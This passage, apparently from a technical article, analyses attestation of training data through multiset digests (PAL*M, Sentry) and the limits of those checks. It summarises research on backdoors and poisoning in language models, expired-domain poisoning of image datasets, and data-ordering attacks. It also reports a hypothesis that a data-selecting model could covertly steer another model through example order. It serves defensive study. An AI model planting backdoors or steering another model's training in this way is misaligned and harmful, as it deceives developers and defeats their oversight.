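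The formal version compares two games. In the first, an adversary A supplies all n pairs. A wins if the final product equals the reference digest even though at least one record is wrong for its number. In the second, a program B wins by producing two different multisets with the same digest. For every adversary A and every dataset, there is a program B such that

Pr(A wins the first game) ≤ Pr(B wins the second game).

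If A could pass the check with wrong data once in a thousand attempts, B would find a collision at least that often. The proof builds B out of A:

1. B runs A and writes down the n pairs that A supplies. Call this collection M₂, and call the indexed dataset M₁.
2. If A wins, the running product equals the reference digest. The hash is incremental, so the running product is the digest of M₂. M₁ and M₂ therefore have the same digest.
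3. If A wins, at least one read i also returned the wrong bytes, so M₂ contains a pair (pᵢ, rᵢ) in which rᵢ differs from d[pᵢ]. M₁ contains only one pair with the number pᵢ, and that pair is (pᵢ, d[pᵢ]). So M₂ contains a pair that M₁ lacks, and the two multisets are different.
4. B outputs M₁ and M₂, which are a collision.

Index binding matters in step 3. Suppose the disk swaps the first two records of the dataset A, B, C from the earlier examples. With index numbers, M₁ is {(1, A), (2, B), (3, C)} and M₂ is {(1, B), (2, A), (3, C)}. These multisets differ, so their digests can match only if the attacker has found a collision. Without index numbers, both multisets would be {A, B, C} and their digests would match, so the attacker would have delivered the wrong record at two positions without needing a collision.

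The program must also encode each pair of record and index unambiguously, as Bellare and Micciancio do with fixed-width positions. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the hash input as the record joined to its index, but their proof treats the two as separate elements of a pair.

The inequality alone guarantees little. Any hash that compresses its input has collisions, so a program that prints one always exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. The theorem is informative because its proof shows how to build B from A with hardly any extra work. An attacker who can cheat in practice can therefore also find collisions in practice, which takes about 2^112 steps for *PAL\*M*'s 2,048-bit prime.

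The theorem allows the attacker A to choose the numbers pᵢ as well as the data, although in a real run the training program chooses those numbers. The inequality also holds for every dataset, including one that a dishonest trainer picked because it seemed easy to imitate.

The proof also requires only set-collision resistance from the hash, the weaker of the two properties that Clarke and colleagues defined, because index binding makes M₁ a set. If the training program requests each number exactly once, M₂ is also a set.

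### Every record exactly once

The proof supports slightly more than the theorem states. Unless someone has found a collision, matching digests mean that M₁ and M₂ are the same multiset, so the run used each number from 1 to n exactly once. In the example modulo 101, the pairs (1, A), (2, B) and (3, C) hash to 17, 45 and 88, and the reference digest is 54. If a run reads record 1 twice and never reads record 3, its digest is 17 × 17 × 45 mod 101 = 77, which doesn't match the reference. An auditor who sees a match therefore doesn't have to rely on the trainer's claim that the run was complete.

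But an honest run that reads the data in any other pattern also fails. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore limit the method to operations on a full dataset, which they describe as common in work with language models. For a program that needs only some of the records, they suggest a Merkle tree, where the work per lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For BookCorpus's 74 million records, that is about 27 levels of hashing. A separate quote could link the root of the tree to the multiset digest, so a trainer could use either one, depending on the task.

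Many training runs go through the same dataset several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. After two epochs, the example's running product is 54 × 54, which leaves 88, so the comparison with 54 fails. The paper doesn't discuss this case, so it doesn't specify whether the program should start a new product for each epoch or what an auditor should compare with a product that spans several epochs. Theorem D.1 covers only runs with exactly n reads.

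The fine-tuning experiments appear to have used a single epoch. Chantasantitam and colleagues say the instruction dataset has over 52,000 records and report about 51,800 hashed records per worker. They do not explain the small difference, but a second epoch would have doubled the count.

Trainers also stop runs early, for example when a model no longer improves on test data. If the run in the example stops after records 1 and 2, the product is 58. Nobody could have published that reference value in advance, because shuffling makes the records read by a given moment a random selection. Missing even a few records makes the comparison fail. For example, PyTorch can optionally skip the last batch if it is incomplete, and a run that skipped it would fail.

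If a run stops early, the product may include records that the model never trained on, because *PAL\*M*'s workers load records in advance. This makes no difference in a complete run, since the model eventually trains on those records.

Trainers usually restart a crashed or paused run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the other values that training needs. To continue the hash, the restarted program would also need the running product from before the interruption. The paper doesn't describe how to save that product on a disk that the attacker controls, or how to check it when the program loads it again.

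*PAL\*M*'s definition of training starts from a model architecture, so it can't take a half-trained model as input. The definition of fine-tuning includes a hash of the starting model, and Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest linking quotes so that the output of one operation is the input of the next. But each quote has its own dataset digest, so an interrupted epoch would produce two partial digests, neither of which would match the reference.

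In the thesis, Chantasantitam lists loading a malicious checkpoint among the attacks that attestation at launch cannot detect, and is concerned that it could manipulate a model's answers once the model is in use. A resumed training run also has to load a checkpoint, and the dataset digest contains no information about the model's weights.

The read-once condition could also matter outside training. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that a model's weights fit in the GPU's memory, and suggest that multiset hashing could also protect weights that have to stay in a mapped file. A language model normally uses all its layers for each token it generates, so a program that fetched them from disk every time would read the same weights many times. The paper doesn't explain how the hash would handle these repeated reads.

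### Tampering shows up only at the end

In the first game, the comparison comes after the last read, and a real run has to wait until then too. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that the reference digest is easy to compute in advance because a complete run reads all the numbers from 1 to n in some order. Halfway through a shuffled run there is no such fixed value, so the running product can't be used to check progress. In the seven-hour GPT-2 run, a false record in the first minute would have gone unnoticed until the end, and the trainer would then have had to discard the model.

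In the published protocol, the protected program does not stop if the data has been tampered with. It puts the digest it computed into the report, which the processor and the quoting enclave authenticate and sign as usual. The quote is therefore genuine whether or not the digest matches the reference value. The auditor detects tampering by comparing the digest with that value, so someone who receives the model and never checks the quote gets no warning.

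The harm depends on who tampered. A trainer who feeds false records into the run gets a model but no acceptable evidence for it, which is what the auditor wants. An honest trainer who rents a machine is worse off, because the machine's owner can ruin a long run by changing one byte on the disk. *PAL\*M* would detect the change but not prevent it. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model, so the owner could do the same to the next run.

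### The order of the training steps

Theorem D.1 holds for any order of the numbers p₁ to pₙ, so a match contains no information about the order. The digest also doesn't record how the program grouped the records into batches. Two runs that use different orders will usually produce different models, because training adjusts the weights after every batch, starting from the result of the previous adjustment.

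Index binding only stops the disk from swapping records. The sampling code, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, chooses which record to request next.

An auditor who cares about the order therefore has to rely on the attested machine image, which includes that code. The auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, has to examine the code to find out how it picks the numbers and where its randomness comes from. Programs usually derive a shuffle from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. Chantasantitam and colleagues say the training configuration specifies the hyperparameters, but they don't mention a seed. If the configuration omits the seed, the same quote is compatible with many different orders.

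### What the Tamarin proof covers

The theorem covers only the digest, so the rest of the protocol could still have flaws, such as a way to get a signature on a false report. Chantasantitam and colleagues looked for such flaws with Tamarin, the protocol checker they also used to model reads from an untrusted disk.

A Tamarin model consists of rules for what each participant can do. The attacker sees everything on an untrusted channel and can delete, replace or invent messages. As *One For All* (2025) explains, Tamarin analyzes any number of simultaneous runs of the protocol, and for each security property it either constructs a proof or finds an attack. It treats cryptography as perfect, so hashes never collide, and a successful proof is no evidence that a 2,048-bit prime is long enough. Theorem D.1 and Tamarin therefore cover different risks.

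The researchers built four models, one for each combination of dataset storage (in memory or memory-mapped) and outputs (public or private). With private outputs, only a hash of the result leaves the protected machine. The table gives the total number of proof steps and the running time for each model.

| Dataset | Outputs | Proof steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | Public | 38 | 89.2 seconds |
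| In memory | Private | 38 | 2.33 seconds |
| Memory-mapped | Public | 98 | 65.7 seconds |
| Memory-mapped | Private | 115 | 5.10 seconds |

The first model took the longest and used about 26 GB of memory because one helper lemma makes Tamarin go through every rule of the protocol.

In all four models, the researchers set out to show that the secret keys stay secret. They also set out to show that the auditor accepts a quote only if the machine image named in it was really installed, the quoting enclave signed the quote after checking the processor's checksum, the inputs were in protected memory, and the output came from running the requested operation on those inputs. The models treat the GPU and the protected virtual machine as one trusted unit and assume that the two have already set up a secure connection. They don't cover an attacker who assigns a different GPU later.

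For mapped data, the program in the model asks the disk for the items in numerical order. Besides the multiset of numbered items, it keeps a hash chain, which depends on their order. Five statements then connect the quote, the multiset, the chain and the output:

- If the auditor accepts a quote for a dataset that isn't empty, the program really did train on the multiset in that quote.
- Two runs with the same chain have the same multiset.
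- Two runs with the same multiset have the same chain.
- Two runs of the same operation with the same chain have the same output.
- Two runs of the same operation with the same multiset have the same output.

Tamarin needed 42 steps to prove that equal chains imply equal multisets, more than for any other lemma. It did not prove the converse, that equal multisets imply equal chains, which the researchers wrote into the model as a "restriction". According to the *Property Specification* chapter of Tamarin's manual, a lemma has to hold for every possible run, while a restriction limits which runs the tool considers.

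A restriction can model a real check. In the Tamarin manual's example, one participant checks a signature, and the model leaves out all runs where the check fails because a real participant would reject the message. *PAL\*M*'s restriction is a mathematical claim rather than a check, since no program ever compares two training runs and rejects one of them. If the claim were false, Tamarin would leave out the runs that disprove it.

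Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge that the claim needs a proof by hand, and refer to the appendix that contains Theorem D.1. The theorem doesn't fully prove the claim, because it shows that the program received the right record for each number, but not the order in which it used the numbers. The claim is still true within the model, because the program there always requests item 1, then item 2, then item 3, so anyone who has the multiset can sort the pairs by number and recover the sequence.

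Two shuffled runs can have equal multisets but different chains. For example, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 give the same pairs in a different sequence. The proof's conclusion that equal multisets lead to equal outputs therefore doesn't hold for shuffled runs. This gap between the model and the software matters because random sampling was the reason for using a multiset hash.

Theorem D.1 covers every order, so the guarantee about which records the program received holds even if the program doesn't go through the dataset from start to finish. The statement that an accepted quote contains the multiset used in training doesn't mention order, and there is no obvious reason why shuffling would break it, but Tamarin has checked it only for start-to-finish runs.

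The printed rules also differ from the software in how they create the report for mapped data with private outputs. The rule uses the chain to represent the dataset, although the text calls this value the multiset hash. This is harmless as long as the chain and the multiset determine each other. In a shuffled run they don't, so the value in the model's report would change with the order, while *PAL\*M*'s actual digest would stay the same.

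The rule for a training step also makes the new model depend only on the requested operation and the latest item, not on the model's previous state. In real training, every earlier batch affects the final weights. The lemmas about equal outputs therefore describe a much simpler process, but those about inputs are unaffected.

### Several machines

On a single machine, the theorem also covers parallel workers, because the program can multiply their products together inside protected memory.

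With several machines, the auditor would have to combine partial digests from separate quotes. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how complicated this would become, what happens if an attacker corrupts some of the machines, and how the system could tolerate machines that behave arbitrarily (Byzantine resilience). The proof of Theorem D.1 assumes that a trustworthy program updates the product after every read, which would have to be true on every machine.

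The digests would also cover only part of what affects the trained model. In the most common form of distributed training, each machine uses its own training records to compute how the weights should change, and the machines then exchange and average these results. A dataset digest doesn't cover the exchanged results, so the auditor would need other evidence that the machines combined them correctly.

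The comparison could fail even if every machine reads only the declared data and hashes it correctly. PyTorch's standard sampler for distributed training gives every machine the same number of records, and by default it repeats a few if the dataset doesn't divide evenly. With 10 records and 4 machines, each machine reads 3, so two of the 12 reads are repeats and the combined digest doesn't match the reference.

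## Which changes to the data does a matching digest rule out?

The proof covers only the bytes that went into the hash, so an auditor has to know which bytes those were. Suppose a training program hashed the record numbers it requested but not the records themselves. Every complete run over n records requests the numbers 1 to n, so any two datasets of n records would produce the same digest. Such a digest proves which entries on a list the run requested (membership), but not what those entries contained. A digest of file names or web addresses has the same weakness, because someone can replace a file without changing its name or address.

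This matters because some of the largest image datasets are just lists of names. LAION-5B consists of about five billion web addresses with captions. Anyone who wants the images, several hundred terabytes in total, has to download them from the original websites. Publishers release datasets this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

### Images on expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could exploit such lists. Domain names are rented, and anyone can register one if its owner stops paying. The new owner can then put any file at the old addresses. They can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new images.

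The researchers examined ten datasets and found addresses on expired domains in all of them. At July 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten would have cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, 0.01% is roughly 40,000. COYO-700M's publishers spent nearly a year compiling their list, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that were for sale for less than $1,000 in total.

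Changing such a small share of a dataset can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified an image they had chosen in advance. In a second test, they got a filter for adult content to flag a harmless image in more than 90% of attempts.

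The researchers bought some of the expired domains to count how many people were still downloading the datasets. They returned an error message instead of an image, and didn't tamper with anyone else's data. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

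### A hash for every image

LAION had published hashes for a version of LAION-5B, but these covered only the text of each web address and caption, so they would still match if the image at an address changed.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers hash the bytes of each image instead, using a function such as SHA-256, and include the result in the list. The download program hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match. This prevents the attack if the publisher is honest and computed the hashes before anyone replaced an image.

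A strict hash check also rejects images that websites have changed for innocent reasons, such as compressing them again, cropping them or uploading a sharper version. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), 2.9 million were still online at the same addresses in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, probably almost all of them harmless.

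A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for pictures that look alike, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M includes these hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the researchers concluded that this wouldn't stop the attack. They left open how to allow harmless changes without allowing malicious ones.

Even an innocent change, such as recompressing one photograph, makes the comparison fail when an auditor uses a single multiset hash for the whole dataset, and the mismatch doesn't identify the photograph. With a separate hash for each image, the user would lose only the changed images. A reference digest is therefore much better suited to a dataset that the supplier distributes as fixed files than to one that each user downloads afresh from the web.

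Hosts of CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION collections have acted on the proposal and now publish SHA-256 hashes of the images, according to the revised version of the paper, whose latest measurements date from 2023. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded. But the web datasets MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out without hashes in 2023, after the attack became public.

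Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had hashes of the image contents. The researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each, and only one script per dataset could verify the hashes.

### Which changes alter the digest?

The table compares a digest of the names alone, a digest of the records, and a digest of the records with index binding, which hashes each record together with its position. The last column uses the example modulo 101, where the records A, B, C and D hash to 17, 45, 88 and 12, and the reference digest of A, B and C without index binding is 54. The table applies to a multiplicative hash like the one in *PAL\*M*, with no collisions and a run that otherwise reads every record once.

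| Change | Names only | Records | Records with index binding | Example, without index binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution after declaration (D replaces B) | Same | Changes | Changes | 54 becomes 75 |
| Changed label | Same, unless the list includes labels | Changes if the record includes the label | Changes if the record includes the label | Depends on the new record's hash |
| Insertion (D is extra) | Changes | Changes | Changes | 54 becomes 42 |
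| Omission (B is missing) | Changes | Changes | Changes | 54 becomes 82 |
| Duplication (B occurs twice) | Changes | Changes | Changes | 54 becomes 6 |
| Swapped positions (A and B trade places) | Same | Same | Changes | Stays 54 |
| Poison already in the declared dataset | Same | Same | Same | Stays 54 |
| Same records, different training order | Same | Same | Same | Stays 54 |

A matching digest may not rule out changed labels, because datasets often store labels separately. The CIFAR-10 records that Gan and Ghodsi hash have room only for the colour values. A digest of those records alone would stay the same if someone relabelled a cat as a dog, so an auditor would have to find out whether another hash covers the labels. LAION's early hashes instead covered the caption but not the picture. Separate labels are mostly not a problem when a language model trains on plain text, because the model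 learns to predict the next token of the record itself.

The duplication row wouldn't always hold for XOR or LtHash, where enough extra copies of a record cancel out. The insertion and omission rows apply only to data the attested program reads, so the digest doesn't change if the trainer uses other data before or after that run.

### Poison in the declared dataset

A matching digest does not rule out poisoning that happened before the supplier computed the reference digest, because an honest run on the poisoned dataset still reads exactly the declared records. If the trainer finds and removes the poisoned records, the digests will no longer match, and someone has to compute a new reference digest for the cleaned dataset.

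This can happen even when the publisher is honest. Many language datasets use Wikipedia's official snapshots, which copy every article at regular intervals. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot copies an article before they do, the vandalised version stays in that snapshot for good. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, though they expected edit limits and bans to keep the real figure lower.

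A hash of the snapshot would be correct and match for every user. The researchers therefore suggested changes to how Wikipedia makes snapshots, such as delaying publication of each one so that trusted moderators' corrections can go in first.

Earlier experiments on poisoning large language models usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share would soon mean an unrealistic amount of poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to affect a model.

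The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

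The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant clearly degraded output. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

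A dataset check that tolerated even tiny differences would therefore be of little use against this kind of poisoning. An exact digest detects documents added after the declaration, whether there are 250 or just one, but it doesn't help find 250 documents that were already in a dataset of 260 billion tokens when it was declared.

The gibberish backdoor is simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives realistic post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Additional training on clean text weakened it slowly. Fine-tuning on examples that directly contradicted the behaviour (German questions with English answers) almost eliminated it in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

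Later studies disagree about how well poison survives. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put them through clean post-training as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoors survived post-training and were stronger in the larger models. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor. But the main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training data, far more than 250 documents. With 2,500 documents the effect was weak, and that result comes from a single training run. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to create a lasting backdoor.

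Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with model size. They tried to make models favour one company over a competitor. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both results could be right, because these models were mostly smaller than those of Hu and colleagues, and a general preference differs from a backdoor with a trigger.

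Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text planted in web page comments would end up in a training dataset. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of their simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting.

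The finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share applies to backdoors. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much random poison harms a model's predictions on ordinary text, and found that this damage did grow with the poisoned share.

A matching digest is still useful if the declared dataset turns out to contain poisoned records. If someone discovers them a year later, an auditor with the digests can tell which attested runs read them. Without a matching digest, inspecting the declared dataset would reveal little about the model, because the trainer might have used different data.

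### The same records in a different order

A multiset hash gives the same digest for the same records in any order, but their order can change the trained model. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 4, and each record moves it halfway towards that record's target. One record has the target 0 and the other has 10. If the record with target 0 comes first, the weight goes from 4 to 2 and then to 6. If the other comes first, the weight goes from 4 to 7 and then to 3.5.

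Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, use a standard approximation to explain the difference. Let w be the weights at the start and η the learning rate, which determines the size of each step. For batch j, let gⱼ be the gradient (the direction and rate at which the error increases) at the starting weights, and let Hⱼ describe how that gradient changes as the weights move. After one pass through the data, the weights are approximately

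w − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ

where the second sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. The first sum is the same in any order, just like the sum in an additive multiset hash. The second sum depends on which batch came first.

In the example, η is 0.5, the gradients are 4 and −6, and H is 1. The part that ignores order gives 4 − 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 5. The correction is 0.25 × 4 = 1 if the target 0 comes first, and 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5 if the target 10 comes first. The results are therefore 6 and 3.5, as before. Smaller steps make order matter less. With a learning rate of 0.05, the two results would be 4.11 and 4.085.

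Shumailov and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the order of the training data. An image classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10 reached 90.5% accuracy on test images. When the attacker rearranged whole batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also moved individual records between batches, the classifier soon did no better than random guessing. In both cases the attacker used every record once per epoch and changed none of them. But for a program that sorted news articles by topic, rearranging whole batches made almost no difference.

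The paper is best known for showing that an attacker can plant a backdoor using only genuine, unaltered data. Besides changing the order, the attacker in the backdoor experiments chose which records went into certain batches, so some records could appear several times and others not at all. In a run that should read every record exactly once, these repeats and omissions would change the digest.

The experiments also differ from the runs that *PAL\*M* covers, because its comparison works for a single pass. In the experiments, the image classifiers trained for 100 epochs or more, and the attacker collected the data during the first epoch and interfered only afterwards. The 2021 results are good evidence that order can matter a lot, but they don't measure how much it matters in one pass over a large text dataset.

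Later evidence suggests a smaller effect, at least in the settings researchers have tested. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports an attack that chose which examples a model saw at the start of training and left the data and labels unchanged. After several epochs, the attacked models were less accurate than normally trained ones but had all continued to improve, and the paper calls the effect modest.

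Training on data in a particular order can also improve a model's results. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), language models trained on text sorted by estimated difficulty did better than models trained on the same text shuffled. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three ways of sorting text by linguistic features. The differences in training stability were smaller for larger models.

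The order of training examples can even determine whether poisoning works. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same mix of clean and poisoned examples in different orders, the backdoor was strongest when the poisoned examples were scattered at random. It mostly disappeared when they all came first, because the later clean examples undid it. An auditor who knew that a declared dataset contained poisoned examples therefore couldn't tell from an order-independent digest whether the model had a working backdoor.

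Shumailov and colleagues list several places where an attacker could interfere with the order of the data, including the disk, the operating system and the software that picks the samples. Index binding addresses only swaps made below the sampling software, so the auditor has to rely on the attested code to rule out interference within that software.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) argues that harmful ordering might not need an attacker. If one model selects training data for another and developers reward it for good results, it could learn to influence the second model through the order of the examples, without anyone intending this. The paper recommends shuffling the data with a separate process that the first model can't influence. Shumailov and colleagues had already called on developers to show where the randomness behind their batches comes from.

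## What else must hold before an auditor can rely on a match?

A matching digest connects a training run to a published number. Before using the match to support a claim about a finished model, the auditor has to trace that number back to the declared data, follow the data through preparation and training to the model, and trust the hardware that signed the evidence.

### Who computes the reference digest, and from which copy?

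*Sentry* relies on the dataset's supplier for the reference digest, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that suppliers are honest and that nobody else can sign in their name. *PAL\*M* relies on a "trusted authority", and Chantasantitam and colleagues name Intel and NVIDIA as examples. Those companies can supply reference values for their own chips and firmware, but not for other people's training data.

Anyone who downloads a public dataset can compute its digest. With a private dataset, the trainer may be the only party that has a copy. If the trainer supplies the reference digest, a match shows that the run used the dataset with that digest, but not what the dataset contains. The trainer still can't later present different data as the training set without finding a collision. If the trainer also supplies a *PAL\*M* quote for the dataset's attribute statistics, the auditor can learn something about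 the data without seeing it.

Datasets also exist in several versions. The fine-tuning experiments with *PAL\*M* used alpaca-cleaned, a corrected version of Stanford's Alpaca collection of instructions and answers. The two share much of their content, but a digest of the original can't be used to check a run on the corrected version. If a declaration named only "Alpaca", the auditor would have to guess which version the trainer meant.

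### Which bytes represent a record?

Even if both sides have the same copy, they need a canonical encoding, a rule that turns each record into exactly one string of bytes. The original CIFAR-10 files store all of a picture's red values first, then the green, then the blue. Gan and Ghodsi hash an array of 32 by 32 by 3 values, a layout that normally keeps the three colours of each pixel together. Both layouts contain the same 3,072 values, but in a different order, so the hashes differ. Token sequences have a similar problem. A sequence of 1,024 GPT-2 tokens takes 2,048 bytes if the program stores each token number in 16 bits, and 4,096 bytes if it uses 32.

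In *Sentry*, suppliers hash the data before encoding it for storage. This works with a lossless format, because the user's program gets the original bytes back when it decodes the data. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, discards some detail, so a hash of the original picture wouldn't match a hash of the decoded one. Gan and Ghodsi don't discuss this case.

In their text experiment, the program pads shorter samples so that all samples in a batch are the same length. The design requires hashing before any such transformation, yet the researchers set the size of the hashed block to the padded length. If the hash includes the padding, a sample's hash depends on the longest sample in its batch, which can change with every shuffle. The researchers don't explain how the supplier's digest would account for this.

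*PAL\*M* hashes each record together with its index, but Chantasantitam and colleagues don't describe how their Python program converts a record to bytes. An authority would need to know this to compute a matching reference digest.

### Linking a file hash to a multiset digest

A supplier may have published only an ordinary hash of the dataset, and nobody can calculate the multiset digest from that. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with what they call measurement binding:

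1. An attested program reads the dataset and computes both an ordinary hash F and a multiset digest M.
2. The program joins the two values, hashes the result, and includes h(F‖M) in a signed quote.
3. The auditor takes F from the supplier and M from the quote for the training run, and computes h(F‖M).
4. If the result equals the value in the binding quote, F and M belong to the same dataset, unless someone has found a collision in h.

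The auditor doesn't need the data for any of this. But the program has to feed the same bytes to both hash functions, and a mapped file could change between two reads. F also has to cover exactly what the supplier hashed. A hash of a compressed archive, for example, won't equal a hash of the unpacked files.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report a binding time of 3.65 milliseconds per record for their test on a hundredth of BookCorpus, which took 337.5 seconds. At that rate, one worker would need about 2,700 seconds to process the subset's roughly 740,000 records, so the two figures agree only if eight workers shared the records, as in the other dataset experiments.

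### From raw text to tokens

Data often changes form before training. A trainer might declare the text of BookCorpus, but the GPT-2 run read token sequences. The digest in the training quote therefore covers the tokenized dataset, which the declaration doesn't include.

*PAL\*M*'s quote for the preparation step connects the declared data to the training quote because it contains the digests of both the original and the prepared dataset. The auditor compares the original dataset's digest with the reference value for the declared data, and the prepared dataset's digest with the one in the training quote.

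The two digests don't show how the data was prepared. Preparation can include removing damaged records, shortening long ones, and splitting the data into parts for training and testing. A program that tokenized every novel and one that first discarded half of them would both produce a valid quote. The auditor therefore has to examine the preprocessing code, which the hash of the attested machine image identifies.

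In the revised paper, the evidence for training includes a hash of the tokenizer, but this doesn't by itself show that preprocessing used the same tokenizer. The evidence for preprocessing lists only the two datasets and, if the program used one, the GPU.

This step has a large overhead only when the data is memory-mapped. When 1% of BookCorpus was held in memory, attesting the preparation added about one second to a four-minute job.

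*Sentry* doesn't need a separate quote for preparation because it hashes the samples before transforming them. But its running sum doesn't cover the transformations, so it doesn't show what the model received. A user who wrote the transformation code already knows what it does, but an outside auditor would need evidence about it. *PAL\*M* hashes the prepared records, which are closer to what the model learns from, and needs the extra quote to connect them to the declaration.

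### One quote for each step

A training quote covers a single run. Companies usually train a model in several stages and often compress the finished weights before deployment. Each of these steps changes the weights, so the model's hash after one step won't match its hash after the next.

Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore define a quote for later changes to a model, including fine-tuning, quantization and pruning (removing less important weights). The quote contains hashes of the starting model, finished model, tokenizer and configuration, and an identifier for the type of change. If the change uses a dataset or an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a model), the quote includes hashes of those too.

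The auditor can join these quotes into a chain by checking that the output of each step is the input of the next. Chantasantitam and colleagues give the example of joining a fine-tuning quote to one for a model's answer. A longer chain could look like this, where F is a file hash, M1 to M3 are dataset digests, and W1 to W3 are hashes of models:

| Quote | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement binding | Declared dataset | F and M1 |
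| Preparation | M1 | M2 |
| Training | M2 | W1 |
| Fine-tuning | W1 and M3 | W2 |
| Quantization | W2 | W3 |
| Answering a question | W3 and the question | The answer |

The fine-tuning dataset, M3, needs its own reference digest and, if the trainer prepared it separately, its own preparation quote. Further training between two attested steps would change the weights, so the starting hash in the next quote would not match the output hash in any earlier quote. A complete chain is therefore also evidence that the trainer didn't add a secret stage between the attested ones.

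The published experiments don't include a complete chain for any large model. The fine-tuning tests started from Llama, Gemma and Phi models that other companies had already trained. A quote from one of these tests can show that the run used the 52,000 declared instruction records. But it identifies the starting model only by a hash, so it provides no evidence about the far larger body of text used to train that model.

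An auditor who has the finished model can hash it and compare the result with the last quote in the chain. Many companies let users send questions to a model but don't release its weights. For such models, *PAL\*M* can produce a quote with hashes of the question, answer, model and tokenizer.

This is slow for a single question. Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the program also had to hash the model. For a session with 50 questions, the time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds, because the program had to hash the model only once.

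A company could also ask the model many times and present only the favourable answers. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the auditor publish random challenges that expire, or accept only quotes that cover whole sessions.

### Can the auditor trust the hardware?

To rely on a match, an auditor must also trust the hardware that signed each attestation quote in the chain. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the processor, the TDX module and the GPU work as described, and that only the attestation mechanism can use the signing key.

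*PAL\*M* excludes physical attacks such as attaching equipment to the memory connections and swapping GPUs. It also leaves defences against side channels to other work. A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as a program's running time or power use, that can reveal a secret. The paper acknowledges that side channels are common and can leak keys, and five of the six papers it cites on this point concern TDX, the technology that *PAL\*M* uses.

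In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract keys from machines with Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The researchers also showed that someone with such keys could defeat NVIDIA's protection for GPUs and run AI workloads without hardware isolation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek.

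AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the attack had succeeded, but it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. SC Media reported that Intel didn't intend to issue any either.

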